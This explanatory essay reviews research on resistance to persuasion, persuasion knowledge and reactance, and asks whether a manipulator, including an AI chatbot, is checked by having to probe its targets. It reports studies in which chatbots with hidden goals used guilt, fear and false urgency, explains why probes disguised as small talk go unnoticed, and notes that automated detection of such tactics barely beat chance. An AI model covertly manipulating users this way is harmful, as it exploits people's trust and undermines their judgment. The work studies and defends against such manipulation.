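# Reactance and resistance to noticed persuasion, and what they cost a manipulator who must experiment to learn what works

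## The question and the terms it needs

Resistance to persuasion is the tendency of people to ignore, dispute or defy attempts to change what they believe or do. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, drew together research on it from psychology, marketing, and the study of health and political campaigns. They began from the observation that persuasion often has little effect, partly because people do not want to be influenced. Some people even move in the opposite direction. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, trace the earliest report of this to a 1944 book by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who noticed "boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. A persuader who knows a person well can perhaps avoid these reactions, but one who doesn't has to find out what works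 by trying, and each attempt gives the person a chance to notice and resist. The question is how much this protects the person.

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter the centre, and a campaign group runs a chatbot to raise support for the plan. Dana, who drives to work, opens the chat. The chatbot asks whether she has children, and she says she has two. It then tells her that a parent who opposes the charge is putting her convenience above her children's lungs. Dana replies that she doesn't need a guilt trip and is tempted to vote against the plan. The chatbot apologises and asks what worries her about it. She answers that she works nights and there are no buses at four in the morning. The chatbot points her to an exemption for night journeys. Dana had not heard of it, and she writes that the plan sounds fairer than she thought.

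Dana is the target, the person whose belief or behaviour someone is trying to change. The chatbot is an adaptive manipulator, which means a persuader, human or AI, that changes its approach based on how the target responds. The term covers honest persuaders as well as dishonest ones. A probe is an action that a persuader takes at least partly to learn how a target responds. The questions about children and about her worries were both probes. The guilt message also served as one, since her reply ruled out a whole line of approach.

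Detection means that the target notices an influence attempt, or a probe, under way. Dana detected the guilt trip, but she did not detect that the harmless question before it had set it up, and she may have taken the later question for courtesy. Resistance is any response that makes an attempt less effective than it would have been. Dana's retort was resistance, and closing the window would have been too. Backfire, or boomerang, means that the target moves away from the persuader's goal and ends up further from it than with no attempt. Dana's irritation was resistance, but she ended up warmer towards the charge than she began, so the conversation as a whole did not backfire.

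### The protective argument

Conversations like Dana's suggest a reason to think that people are safer from manipulation than the manipulator's skill alone would imply. In full, the argument runs:

1. A manipulator that lacks an accurate model of a person cannot predict which approach will work on that person, so it has to experiment.
2. The person can notice the experiments.
3. People resist influence that they notice.
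4. Therefore, ignorance of a person is costly to anyone who wants to manipulate them.

Each premise is plausible, but "can notice" and "costly" are vague. For targets to be protected as the argument claims, five things must be true: the manipulator needs probes; the target often notices them; noticing produces resistance; the resistance removes a large part of the manipulator's influence; and the manipulator cannot easily recover, whether by apologising, changing tactics or moving on to somebody else. If each were true in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would be true in only about one case in three.

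The usual argument that a manipulator needs probes is that intelligence does not replace information. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* offers a chess analogy, in which a program far beyond human strength loses to a mediocre player because it is allowed only half its pieces. An AI that reaches a person only through text or audio has to get enough data from that person to model them, and the person can shut the laptop. But the same essay doubts that people differ enough for individual tailoring to gain much over about 100 standard profiles, and some evidence supports that doubt. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest public study of AI persuasion, in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Views moved about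 10 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group. Models that included more facts moved people further, whereas fitting the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. If one approach works on nearly everybody, the manipulator can skip the probing, and the argument that the need to probe protects people does not apply. Political argument may be an easy case, though. Talking one particular person into handing over their savings presumably takes more knowledge of them.

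Sperber, Clément and colleagues give a general reason to expect people to notice when someone is trying to persuade them. They argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, and that without these, relying on what others communicate might not be worth the risk. Someone with such mechanisms can still fail to notice why she is being asked about her children. Two theories connect noticing to resistance. According to the persuasion knowledge model, people learn persuaders' tactics and how to cope with them. According to reactance theory, a threat to someone's freedom creates a motive to restore it.

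Dana's case is awkward for the last step of the argument. She noticed the attempt to persuade her, resented it, and said so, but the chatbot recovered with one apology and one question. Her complaint even helped the chatbot by showing it what not to try again.

### Weaker persuasion, no effect and backfire

A persuasion attempt can work less well than it would have, do nothing, or backfire, and these outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose Dana's support for the charge is 50 on a 0–100 scale and would stay there if nobody approached her. A good message that she does not see through raises it to 58. If she does see through it, her support might rise to less than 58, stay at 50, or fall below 50.

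| What happens | Support afterwards | Effect of the attempt | Lost through detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana does not notice | 58 | +8 | none |
| She notices, and the message works less well | 53 | +3 | 5 |
| She notices, and the message does nothing | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| She notices, and the message backfires | 46 | −4 | 12 |

Dana resists in every row in which she notices, but the manipulator's reasons to hold back differ greatly between rows. Let *p* be the probability that Dana notices. If noticing only weakens the message, the expected effect is 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 8 − 5*p*, which is still a gain of 3 points when detection is certain. If noticing cancels the message, the expected effect is 8 − 8*p*, which never falls below zero. If noticing makes the message backfire, the expected effect is 8 − 12*p*, and the manipulator loses by trying once *p* exceeds two thirds. So evidence that noticed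 messages persuade less doesn't by itself show that a manipulator would do better to keep quiet. Keeping quiet is better only if detection causes backfire or does damage beyond the single question, which could happen if Dana trusts the chatbot less tomorrow or warns her neighbours.

The definition of backfire includes the words "than with no attempt at all" because support can change for reasons other than the message. If bad news about the scheme would have lowered Dana's support to 44 anyway, an end point of 46 would have been a small success. Researchers therefore use a control group that gets no message, and Guess and Coppock define backlash, their word for backfire, as an effect with the wrong sign relative to that control. Nobody can observe both what Dana thinks after the message and what she would have thought without it, so experiments yield averages, and a positive average can hide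 backfire in part of the audience. If three quarters of an audience gain 8 points and the other quarter lose 4, the average is still a gain of 5 points.

An average effect in the intended direction therefore doesn't rule out backfire among some people, although an average in the opposite direction would prove it. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, with just under 4,000 people, and estimated effects separately for people who began on different sides. Of 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information. They also checked whether messages made opinions more spread out, as backfire among a minority would. Some messages did in the minimum-wage experiment, but the same thing would happen if everyone moved in the direction of the information by different amounts. Backfire therefore seems rare as a response to plain evidence.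 The experiments used graphs, videos and research summaries, not guilt trips, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people respond when they feel that someone is trying to manipulate them.

If the comparison group also reads something persuasive, a message can appear to backfire even if it didn't. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, some people discussed food supplements with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, while others read a set of cards. In one version of the chatbot condition, people were less likely than the card readers to strengthen their existing preference. But the cards also argued for one side, so this result doesn't show whether the chatbot did worse than no message at all.

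Not every failure to persuade is a case of resistance. Fransen and colleagues distinguish motivated resistance, in which people actively try to keep their present attitude, from a lack of change, which can result from a clumsy message alone. They also list reluctance to change as a motive for resistance, and this requires no suspicion of the persuader. To learn how much detection reduces persuasion, an experimenter has to hold the message fixed and vary only whether people notice its purpose.

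### Reading the effect sizes

Percentage points describe a change in a share. If 40 per cent of people sign a petition without a message and 45 per cent sign with it, the message added 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 12.5 per cent. Points on a 0–100 attitude scale like Dana's measure how far opinion moved, not how many people changed sides.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. The result is called Cohen's *d*. If support for the charge has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 8-point gain from the unnoticed message is *d* = 0.4, and the 5-point loss in the mildest case of detection is *d* = 0.25.

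The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well one thing predicts another, in this case how well receiving the message predicts a person's opinion. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.4 is an *r* of just under 0.2. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain *r* with an example in which 100 of 200 people are treated and 100 of the 200 have a good outcome. The percentage of treated people with a good outcome is then 50 + 100*r*/2. With *r* = 0, it is 50 in each group. With *r* = 0.2, 60 of the 100 treated people do well, compared with 40 of the 100 untreated. The example helps build intuition, but it can't forecast how many people a message would win over, because it fixes the overall success rate at half.

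For comparison, Funder and Ozer give an *r* of 0.14 for the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain and 0.26 for the tendency of men to weigh more than women. The average published effect in social psychology is 0.21, which is very likely an overestimate because journals favour significant results. Communicators who seem more credible are more persuasive, but the *r* is only 0.10. An *r* of 0.05 hardly matters in one encounter but can matter a great deal over hundreds of encounters or millions of people. A manipulator's small gains therefore add up across an electorate, but small losses of trust may also add up in one person whom the manipulator has to keep probing, unless that person gets used to the probing.

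### Persuasion and manipulation

Dana's chatbot first tried to shame her, then gave her a fact she could check. Simon calls the second approach persuasion, which changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting the facts. Many definitions add secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence.

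Manipulation does not always depend on secrecy, however. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that familiar examples such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss. The entry sorts most philosophical accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The protective argument applies better to trickery than to pressure. Trickery mostly depends on the target not seeing what is going on, so detection should make it less effective. Pressure, when it works, works on people who have noticed it. For example, a parent who knows why a teenager is nagging may still buy the phone.

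Most experiments test persuasion by argument, or a mixture of argument and manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues came closer than most to testing manipulation itself. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses with that instruction and 8.8 per cent without it. Yet outcomes often did not differ between the two conditions. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because people who changed their minds may have responded to the tactics, to ordinary arguments in the same conversation, or to both. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's position, much as in Dana's case, while disparaging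 other people and sowing doubt about the target's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already refusing to change their mind.

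## How people notice an influence attempt, and how often

Dana saw through the guilt trip but not the question before it. The persuasion knowledge model is the standard account of how people see through some approaches and not others. Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed it in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* because earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) credited the model with inspiring research in consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields.

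### From noticing to coping

In the model, persuasion is an encounter between two parties who each want something. Kirmani and Campbell explain in their chapter *Taking the Target's Perspective* that the target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is what Dana knows about traffic, buses and air quality. Agent knowledge is what she knows about the campaign group and its chatbot. Persuasion knowledge is what she believes about persuasion, for example that people mention children to make a parent feel guilty, that this often works, that it is unfair, and that a blunt reply usually stops it. The persuader also has topic knowledge and persuasion knowledge, plus knowledge of the target, which a manipulator tries to gain by probing.

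The process runs in roughly five steps:

1. Something in the encounter catches the target's attention.
2. She compares it with what she remembers and decides whether somebody is trying to influence her.
3. She infers a motive, sometimes a very specific one. A shopper may wonder whether the assistant praises a dress because it suits her or because it costs more than the others.
4. She judges whether the tactic is likely to work and whether it is fair.
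5. She chooses a response that serves her own goals.

Friestad and Wright call the discovery in the second step a "change of meaning". A customer who meets one salesperson who shares his hobby thinks nothing of it. After the fourth, he may decide that salespeople claim shared hobbies to sell, and from then on he hears the remark as a sales tactic. Children mostly take such behaviour at face value and begin to consider hidden motives at around 11.

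A change of meaning can also happen partway through an encounter. Kirmani and Campbell had 36 business students keep a diary of persuasion attempts for six weeks. One recalled that her older sister, who held parties while their parents were away, had offered her a beer and a cigarette. She felt flattered until her sister pointed out that neither of them could now tell their parents. Kirmani and Campbell observe that people recognise persuasion early with salespeople, because they expect it, and often late with friends and family. They speculate that late recognition does more damage to the relationship. The students found it hardest to cope when one person had two roles, such as a tutor who teaches and also sells further lessons. A chatbot that gives advice on behalf of a campaign also has two roles.

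Detection in the model includes false alarms. If Dana mistakes a council clerk's small talk for a tactic, she will treat the clerk as she would treat a manipulator. The model also counts responses other than refusal as coping. In earlier research, Kirmani and Campbell identified 15 strategies that shoppers use on persuaders. Some are defensive, such as confronting the salesperson, walking away, or bringing a friend who is better at haggling. Others make use of the salesperson. A shopper may ask technical questions to find out whether the assistant knows about computers, or may go along with a recommendation because it suits her. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion tactics made a persuader more credible. Noticing a tactic therefore commonly leads to resistance, but not automatically, even in the theory that people most often cite for that link.

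### Why busy people miss a motive

People can know a tactic well and still fail to recognise it when someone uses it on them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that recognition depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much attention the person has to spare (cognitive capacity).

Campbell and Kirmani tested this with a salesperson who flatters a customer, according to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*. They varied accessibility by placing the flattery either before the purchase, when its commercial purpose is obvious, or after the customer has paid, when it is not. They varied capacity by comparing targets, who had to keep up their side of the conversation, with observers, who only had to watch. They then looked for suspicious thoughts and asked how sincere the salesperson seemed.

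When the compliment came before the purchase, targets and observers were about equally suspicious. When it came afterwards, observers still suspected a motive, but targets were less likely to. The proposed explanation is that people judge one another in two stages. First they automatically form an impression, such as that an assistant who says something nice is nice. Then they correct that impression for the circumstances, such as a sales commission. The correction takes effort, and a target who is thinking about what to say next may never get to it.

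People who receive a compliment may also be less suspicious because they, unlike observers, would like to believe it. But a further experiment suggests this is not the whole explanation. When Campbell and Kirmani first brought persuasion motives to mind through a task unrelated to shopping, busy targets became more suspicious, though they presumably enjoyed the compliment as much as before. Priming people with ideas unrelated to persuasion had the opposite effect and could stop even observers from becoming suspicious. Thinking about persuaders' tactics in general, rather than their motives, did not produce suspicion.

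In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main found that people flattered after a purchase were more suspicious than the situation warranted, which seems inconsistent with this result. But Main's participants were responding to written scenarios, which gave them time to think, so they may have been closer to Campbell and Kirmani's observers than to their targets. If so, people can suspect a compliment that comes after a purchase, and even suspect it too much, but they do so less when they are in the conversation themselves.

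Suspicion may also leave part of the first impression intact. HKUST (2010), a university in Hong Kong, describes an experiment in which people read a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense for an obvious motive. People who had to answer each question within five seconds rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than people who could take their time. The researchers concluded that the favourable reaction remains alongside the corrected one. This suggests that people who notice flattery, and would say so if asked, can still like the flatterer a little more because of it.

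These findings could point either way for a conversation with a chatbot. Dana has to read, think and type, and a chatbot that ends every message with a question keeps her occupied. But she can also stop for ten minutes, scroll up and reread the exchange, which nobody can do in a shop. People may not do this in practice.

### Does more persuasion make people better at spotting it?

*How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022) tested whether heavy advertising makes consumers more knowledgeable about persuasion, as it should if people learn tactics by encountering them. It combined 162 data sets from 140 papers that had measured persuasion knowledge and related the results to advertising spending. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending up to a point, then fell.

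The model predicts the rising part, but the falling part is harder to explain. People who see advertising everywhere may stop paying attention to it, or advertisers with more money may use subtler methods. A comparison across data sets can't easily separate these explanations, or rule out other differences between places and periods with high and low spending. Persuasion knowledge is also different from detection. Kirmani and Campbell describe a widely used scale on which people rate statements such as whether they can see through sales gimmicks. These ratings measure confidence as much as skill, and people tend to be overconfident here, readily accepting that a tactic works on others but not that it works on them. To the extent that studies rely on such ratings, the curve shows how knowledgeable people feel, which may not match how often they notice influence attempts.

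Kirmani and Campbell report a similar pattern. Shoppers who see a company spend heavily on promotion tend to infer that the product is good, but when the effort seems excessive, they start to think that something must be wrong with it. A manipulator who learns by repetition can therefore reveal their purpose through the number of attempts, even if each attempt looks innocent.

### Advertising that looks like news

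The best measurements of how often people notice come from native advertising, which is paid content that imitates the articles around it. For example, a bank might pay for an article about mobile banking that appears in a newspaper's typeface with a small label such as "sponsored content". Researchers know the article is an advertisement, so they can count how many readers realise it.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, showed an article of this kind, paid for by Bank of America, to a representative sample of 800 American adults, except for a few who saw an ordinary article with a display advertisement instead. The researchers varied the label's wording, size and colour, and whether the bank's logo stood beside it. Afterwards they asked participants whether there had been any advertising on the page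 and, if so, where it was and how they could tell. About half said they had seen advertising, but only 9 per cent of those who had read the native advertisement recognised that the article itself was an advertisement.

Clearer labels helped, though not by much in absolute terms. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that 3.4 per cent of readers recognised the advertisement with the label "partner content", 9.8 per cent with "sponsored content", and 12 per cent with an explicit statement that it was a paid advertisement from the bank. Recognition was 11 per cent with a large label on a red background and 5.5 per cent with small grey text. Younger and better educated people recognised the advertisement somewhat more often. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues likewise found, across 61 papers, that disclosing sponsorship increases recognition.

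The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Wojdynski and Evans. In the first, 17 of 242 readers (7 per cent) identified the advertisement. In the second, 17 per cent did, and eye-tracking showed that 40 per cent of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 60 per cent at one at the bottom, and 90 per cent at one in the middle. Many readers must therefore have looked at the label without concluding that they were reading an advertisement. This fits the persuasion knowledge model quite well, because in that model people see a cue first and draw the inference later.

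The figures depend heavily on how researchers ask. A reader who takes "advertising" to mean banners might answer no while knowing that the bank had paid for the article, and Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that they could have missed such people. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn tested whether people could tell paid from unpaid content across a range of examples, and 37 per cent thought the native advertisements were paid for, four times the share in Amazeen and Wojdynski's study. But only 81 per cent recognised ordinary advertisements, so nearly a fifth of answers were wrong even for undisguised advertising. No researcher raises the question in an ordinary conversation, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what people notice unprompted.

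People also recognise advertising more often when they read carefully. Amazeen (2021), in *Native advertising in a mobile era*, told some participants to read an article only for as long as it interested them, and others to read it carefully because they would be asked about its author and source. In a laboratory study of 82 students, 8 per cent of the casual readers and 28 per cent of the careful ones recognised the advertisement. So did 23 per cent of students on a desktop computer and 5 per cent of those on a phone, although the evidence for this difference weakened once Amazeen allowed for other factors. Only about a dozen students recognised the advertisement, so all these percentages are imprecise. In Amazeen's larger online study, 565 people used a device of their choice. Careful readers again recognised the advertisement more often, but the device had no clear effect. False alarms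 were rare in the online study, where 2 per cent of people who read the article under a reporter's name took it for advertising, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw it labelled as sponsored.

A noticing rate of 9 per cent greatly favours the manipulator. In the example from the previous section, an unnoticed message raised Dana's support by 8 points and a message that backfired lowered it by 4. If she noticed 9 per cent of messages and every noticed message backfired, the expected gain would still be 6.9 points per message.

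That figure describes one-off, disguised messages that ask for nothing, so it shouldn't be applied to manipulation in general. People risk nothing by reading about mobile banking, and most have no reason to care who wrote the article. Amazeen and Wojdynski's readers cared so little that only 40 per cent of those who saw it on a traditional newspaper's site could pick out the newspaper afterwards. Someone who is about to transfer her savings has more reason to ask what the other party wants. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people notice scams, but a fairly good guide to how often they notice a probe that resembles small talk.

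### Lies and the habit of believing

Research on lying tests how well people detect deception when they are looking for it. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

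The judges called 47 per cent of lies lies, but they also called 39 per cent of truths lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to tell the two apart is real, and respectable in size next to other effects in social psychology. But it is of little use for deciding whether one particular speaker is lying.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people tend to believe what they hear. In this theory, people presume that others are honest and don't usually consider the alternative. They begin to doubt when prompted by something like an obvious motive to deceive, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. The default makes sense if most of what people hear is true, because constant suspicion would do more harm than occasional deception.

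The theory also implies that 54 per cent is partly a product of the experiments. Judges usually see equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to take account of this. If judges still recognise 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies when a share *t* of statements is true, their accuracy is 0.61*t* + 0.47(1 − *t*). With half the statements true, that is 54 per cent. With nine in ten true, it rises to just under 60 per cent, although the judges are no better at spotting lies. Among 1,000 statements of which 100 are lies, they would accuse 47 liars and 351 honest people, so an accusation would be right about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if they accused people at random. Outside a laboratory, people accuse each other far less often than this, as one would expect if they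 are not normally looking for lies.

The cues people look for don't help them spot lies. Levine (2018) reports that people across cultures, religions and languages believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. A text chatbot shows neither cue, but Dana may not lose much by doing without these cues, since judges do so badly even with them.

These results are less informative about manipulation than they appear, because a manipulator doesn't have to lie. Dana's chatbot never told her anything false. It could ask about her children, learn that she has two, and cite accurate figures on air pollution without triggering even a perfect lie detector. On the other hand, judges in these experiments typically assess strangers whose stories they cannot check. In everyday life, people often find out about a lie later, from a receipt or a mutual friend, which protects them from the next one.

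### Rejecting a claim without suspecting the speaker

These results seem to conflict with the argument by Sperber, Clément and colleagues that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against misinformation. Nine readers in ten fail to recognize an advertisement even when it is labelled. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper on epistemic vigilance, has since argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

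Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two kinds of vigilance, as Sperber and colleagues did. People are vigilant towards the source when they judge who is speaking, how competent they are and what they want, and towards the content when they judge whether the claim is believable given what they already know. Suppose the chatbot tells Dana that the charge will end traffic jams within a week. She has driven in this city for years, so she doesn't believe it, and she would reject the same claim from her best friend without having to question the friend's motives or the chatbot's.

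Native-advertising studies and lie-detection experiments mostly test vigilance towards the source. They show that people often miss the source's intention, but not that those people believe the message. People could therefore be bad at detecting persuaders and still be hard to persuade. For example, a reader who mistakes a bank's article for journalism may still be unconvinced by its praise of mobile banking.

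Users of *DISARM*, an interface that warns people about a manipulative chatbot, behaved much as this distinction would suggest. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* classified 1,927 messages from 238 people who used the interface. Users disputed the content of the advice in 28.4 per cent of messages, for instance by questioning its logic or explaining why it did not fit their situation. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent, although the interface had told them that the chatbot was manipulative. People who more often disputed the content moved slightly less towards the chatbot's goal, but challenging its motives was not reliably linked to how far they moved.

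This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Both correlations are small, and they may arise because stubborn people argue more. These users had also been warned, so some may have attacked the content because they had come to distrust the source. In that case, their arguments resulted partly from noticing the influence attempt. A cleaner test would compare how people treat weak claims with and without any sign that someone is trying to persuade them.

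Researchers still disagree about what people do by default. Truth-default theory holds that people are mostly unsuspicious until something makes them suspicious. Sperber and colleagues think people are always slightly vigilant, much as pedestrians in a crowd trust one another not to collide while keeping half an eye on where everybody is going. Both views predict that someone will chat happily until something seems odd. They differ on how quickly that person would then react, and asking people afterwards what they noticed doesn't settle the question.

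More importantly for a manipulator that needs to experiment, content vigilance works only on claims. It can help Dana reject an exaggerated statistic, but the question "do you have children?" makes no claim that she could find implausible. The same is true of a friendly remark, or a choice between two topics that reveals which one she cares about. Dana can protect herself from such probes only by noticing their purpose, which is the kind of vigilance people are worst at. A strong, true argument also gets past content vigilance, though it is less clear that Dana needs protection from it.

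### What a warning inside the conversation adds

The *DISARM* experiment is most useful for measuring what happens when someone other than the target notices the influence attempt. The researchers analysed responses from 488 Americans interested in advice from an AI model. Each chose a question on a topic about which they had expressed little belief or confidence, then exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked how to manage their money towards high-risk decisions.

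Of the 488 participants, 250 saw what looked like an ordinary chat. The other 238 saw a notice after the third reply, which warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and marked any earlier replies that had used a tactic. After that, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply could see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

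People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 0–100 scale without the interface, compared with 3.3 points with it. The unaided group also showed little sign of noticing the influence attempt. When asked whether the chatbot had good intentions, they averaged 5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.5 among people who had seen the warnings. When the researchers revealed the hidden aim, people in the unaided group more often said they hadn't known about it, while people with the interface more often said it confirmed a suspicion.

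The 12-point difference between the groups is reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to get the interface. The 78 per cent reduction is less reliable. The researchers had picked topics on which each person's first ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise the second time whatever happens in between. If 3 of the points in each group came from this drift, the chatbot's own effect would be 12.3 points without the interface and 0.3 with it, a reduction of nearly 98 per cent. Some participants may also have reported less change because the interface had made it obvious that changing their minds was the wrong response. The warnings cancelled most of the influence, and there was no sign of general backfire, since people with the interface did not on average end up below where they began.

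Outside help seems to add most when people don't notice manipulation on their own. In early interviews with 12 volunteers, the chatbot was so blatant that people recognised the manipulation by themselves and had little use for the tags. The researchers made it subtler for the main study. One volunteer only partly noticed the manipulation, describing "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Someone in that position is already suspicious, and a tag identifies what to be suspicious of. Many users still carried on as before. About 40 per cent of all messages in the group with the interface showed no resistance, though this includes messages sent before the first warning.

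People could rely on such a tool only to a limited extent, because its tags came from notes the chatbot wrote before each reply, recording which tactic it was about to use and why. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels, barely better than chance. The two researchers knew that the chatbot was manipulative, had a list of its 17 possible tactics and could take as long as they liked, while Dana had none of those advantages when the chatbot asked about her children.

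## How a threatened freedom turns into resistance

When the chatbot tried to shame Dana, she rejected its argument and said she was tempted to vote against the plan, although the message had given her no new reason to oppose it. Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, is the usual explanation for responses like hers. It is also the best-known reason to expect that pushing too hard will leave a persuader worse off than saying nothing.

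### From a freedom to its restoration

In Brehm's theory, the process begins with a freedom, which is something a person believes she may do, think or feel. She has to know about the freedom and believe she can act on it, as Reynolds-Tylus explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (2019). Dana believes she may drive into the centre and may vote as she likes. If she didn't know about the vote, nobody could threaten her freedom to choose how she votes.

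A threat is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. It may come from a person or from circumstances, and some researchers consider every attempt to persuade a threat to some extent. The threat produces reactance, an unpleasant arousal that grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. Dana works nights and has no bus, so a message against driving should produce more reactance in her than in someone who drives to the centre twice a year.

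Reactance motivates people to restore the threatened freedom. They can do this directly by doing the forbidden thing or refusing the recommended one, as when someone sees a warning about alcohol and pours a drink. They can also do it indirectly. A student who resents a message about binge drinking may come to like binge drinking more, spend time with people who do it, belittle whoever wrote the message, deny that there is a problem, or smoke cannabis instead.

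These responses harm a manipulator to very different degrees. If Dana votes against the charge, the campaign loses a vote. If she decides that the chatbot is a bully, the chatbot loses credibility for anything else it tells her. If she just enjoys hearing about a driver who defied the charge, the campaign may lose nothing. So the theory predicts that people will feel an urge to restore their freedom, but not that the persuasion will necessarily backfire.

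People also resist a restriction less when they think they can't avoid it. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes research by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons in which people reacted against a restriction that might not take effect, but found reasons to accept one that was certain. Both tendencies were strongest when the restriction affected them personally. Dana's city has only proposed its charge. If the council had already passed it, she might be looking for reasons to accept it.

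In a 1974 experiment by Andreoli, Worchel and Folger, women watched a decision-making process in which the person they were observing either had a say or did not. The women rated the discussion topics as more attractive when that person had no say, although nobody had restricted the women themselves. Andreoli and colleagues concluded that people can feel reactance on someone else's behalf. If so, a manipulator who bullies one member of a group chat may also antagonise those who are only reading.

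### How researchers measure reactance

Andreoli and colleagues inferred reactance from the ratings rather than measuring it. Brehm thought direct measurement was impossible, and for decades most researchers also inferred reactance. Reynolds-Tylus points out that researchers too readily cited it whenever a message failed or backfired. This made the theory hard to test, since messages also fail because they are dull or confusing.

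Dillard and Shen proposed a measure of reactance in 2005. In two experiments, one about flossing and one about alcohol, people read a message that threatened their freedom strongly or weakly. They rated how much they felt the message had threatened their freedom to choose and had tried to decide for them, manipulate them and pressure them. They also rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down what they had been thinking. Coders split these notes into separate thoughts, removed expressions of emotion and anything irrelevant, and sorted the rest into supportive, neutral and negative. The measure consisted of the anger ratings and the number of negative thoughts.

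Dillard and Shen then compared four ways a threat might reduce persuasion: through negative thoughts alone, through anger alone, through both acting separately, or through a single variable underlying both. The last, which they called the intertwined model, fitted the data best in both experiments, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally to it. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies and 4,942 people also favoured it. Researchers therefore now usually treat the two as one variable. The result shows that anger and negative thoughts tend to rise and fall together when people read health messages, but not that they always do.

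Researchers measure perceived threat separately because a message can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar or an ugly typeface. However, one of the four threat items makes the scale mix noticing a tactic with feeling a loss of choice. Someone who calmly spots a trick will agree that the message "tried to manipulate me", which raises her threat score even if she feels as free as before.

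Guilt trips seem to be an exception to the intertwined model. Steindl and colleagues describe a study by Bessarabova and colleagues in which anger and negative thoughts about guilt appeals did not correlate. Guilt led directly to anger, but it led to negative thoughts only through people's awareness that the message was a guilt appeal. If the same holds for Dana, the message about her children's lungs could have irritated her before she recognised the tactic, but she would have begun to argue back only afterwards.

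The timing of a threat also seems to matter. In research by Silvia, a threat at the end of a message made people disagree directly, but the disagreement faded. A threat at the beginning led people to argue against the message and doubt its source, and their disagreement lasted. A manipulator who has to experiment may therefore lose more from a clumsy opening than from a clumsy ending, because the target reads everything after it with suspicion.

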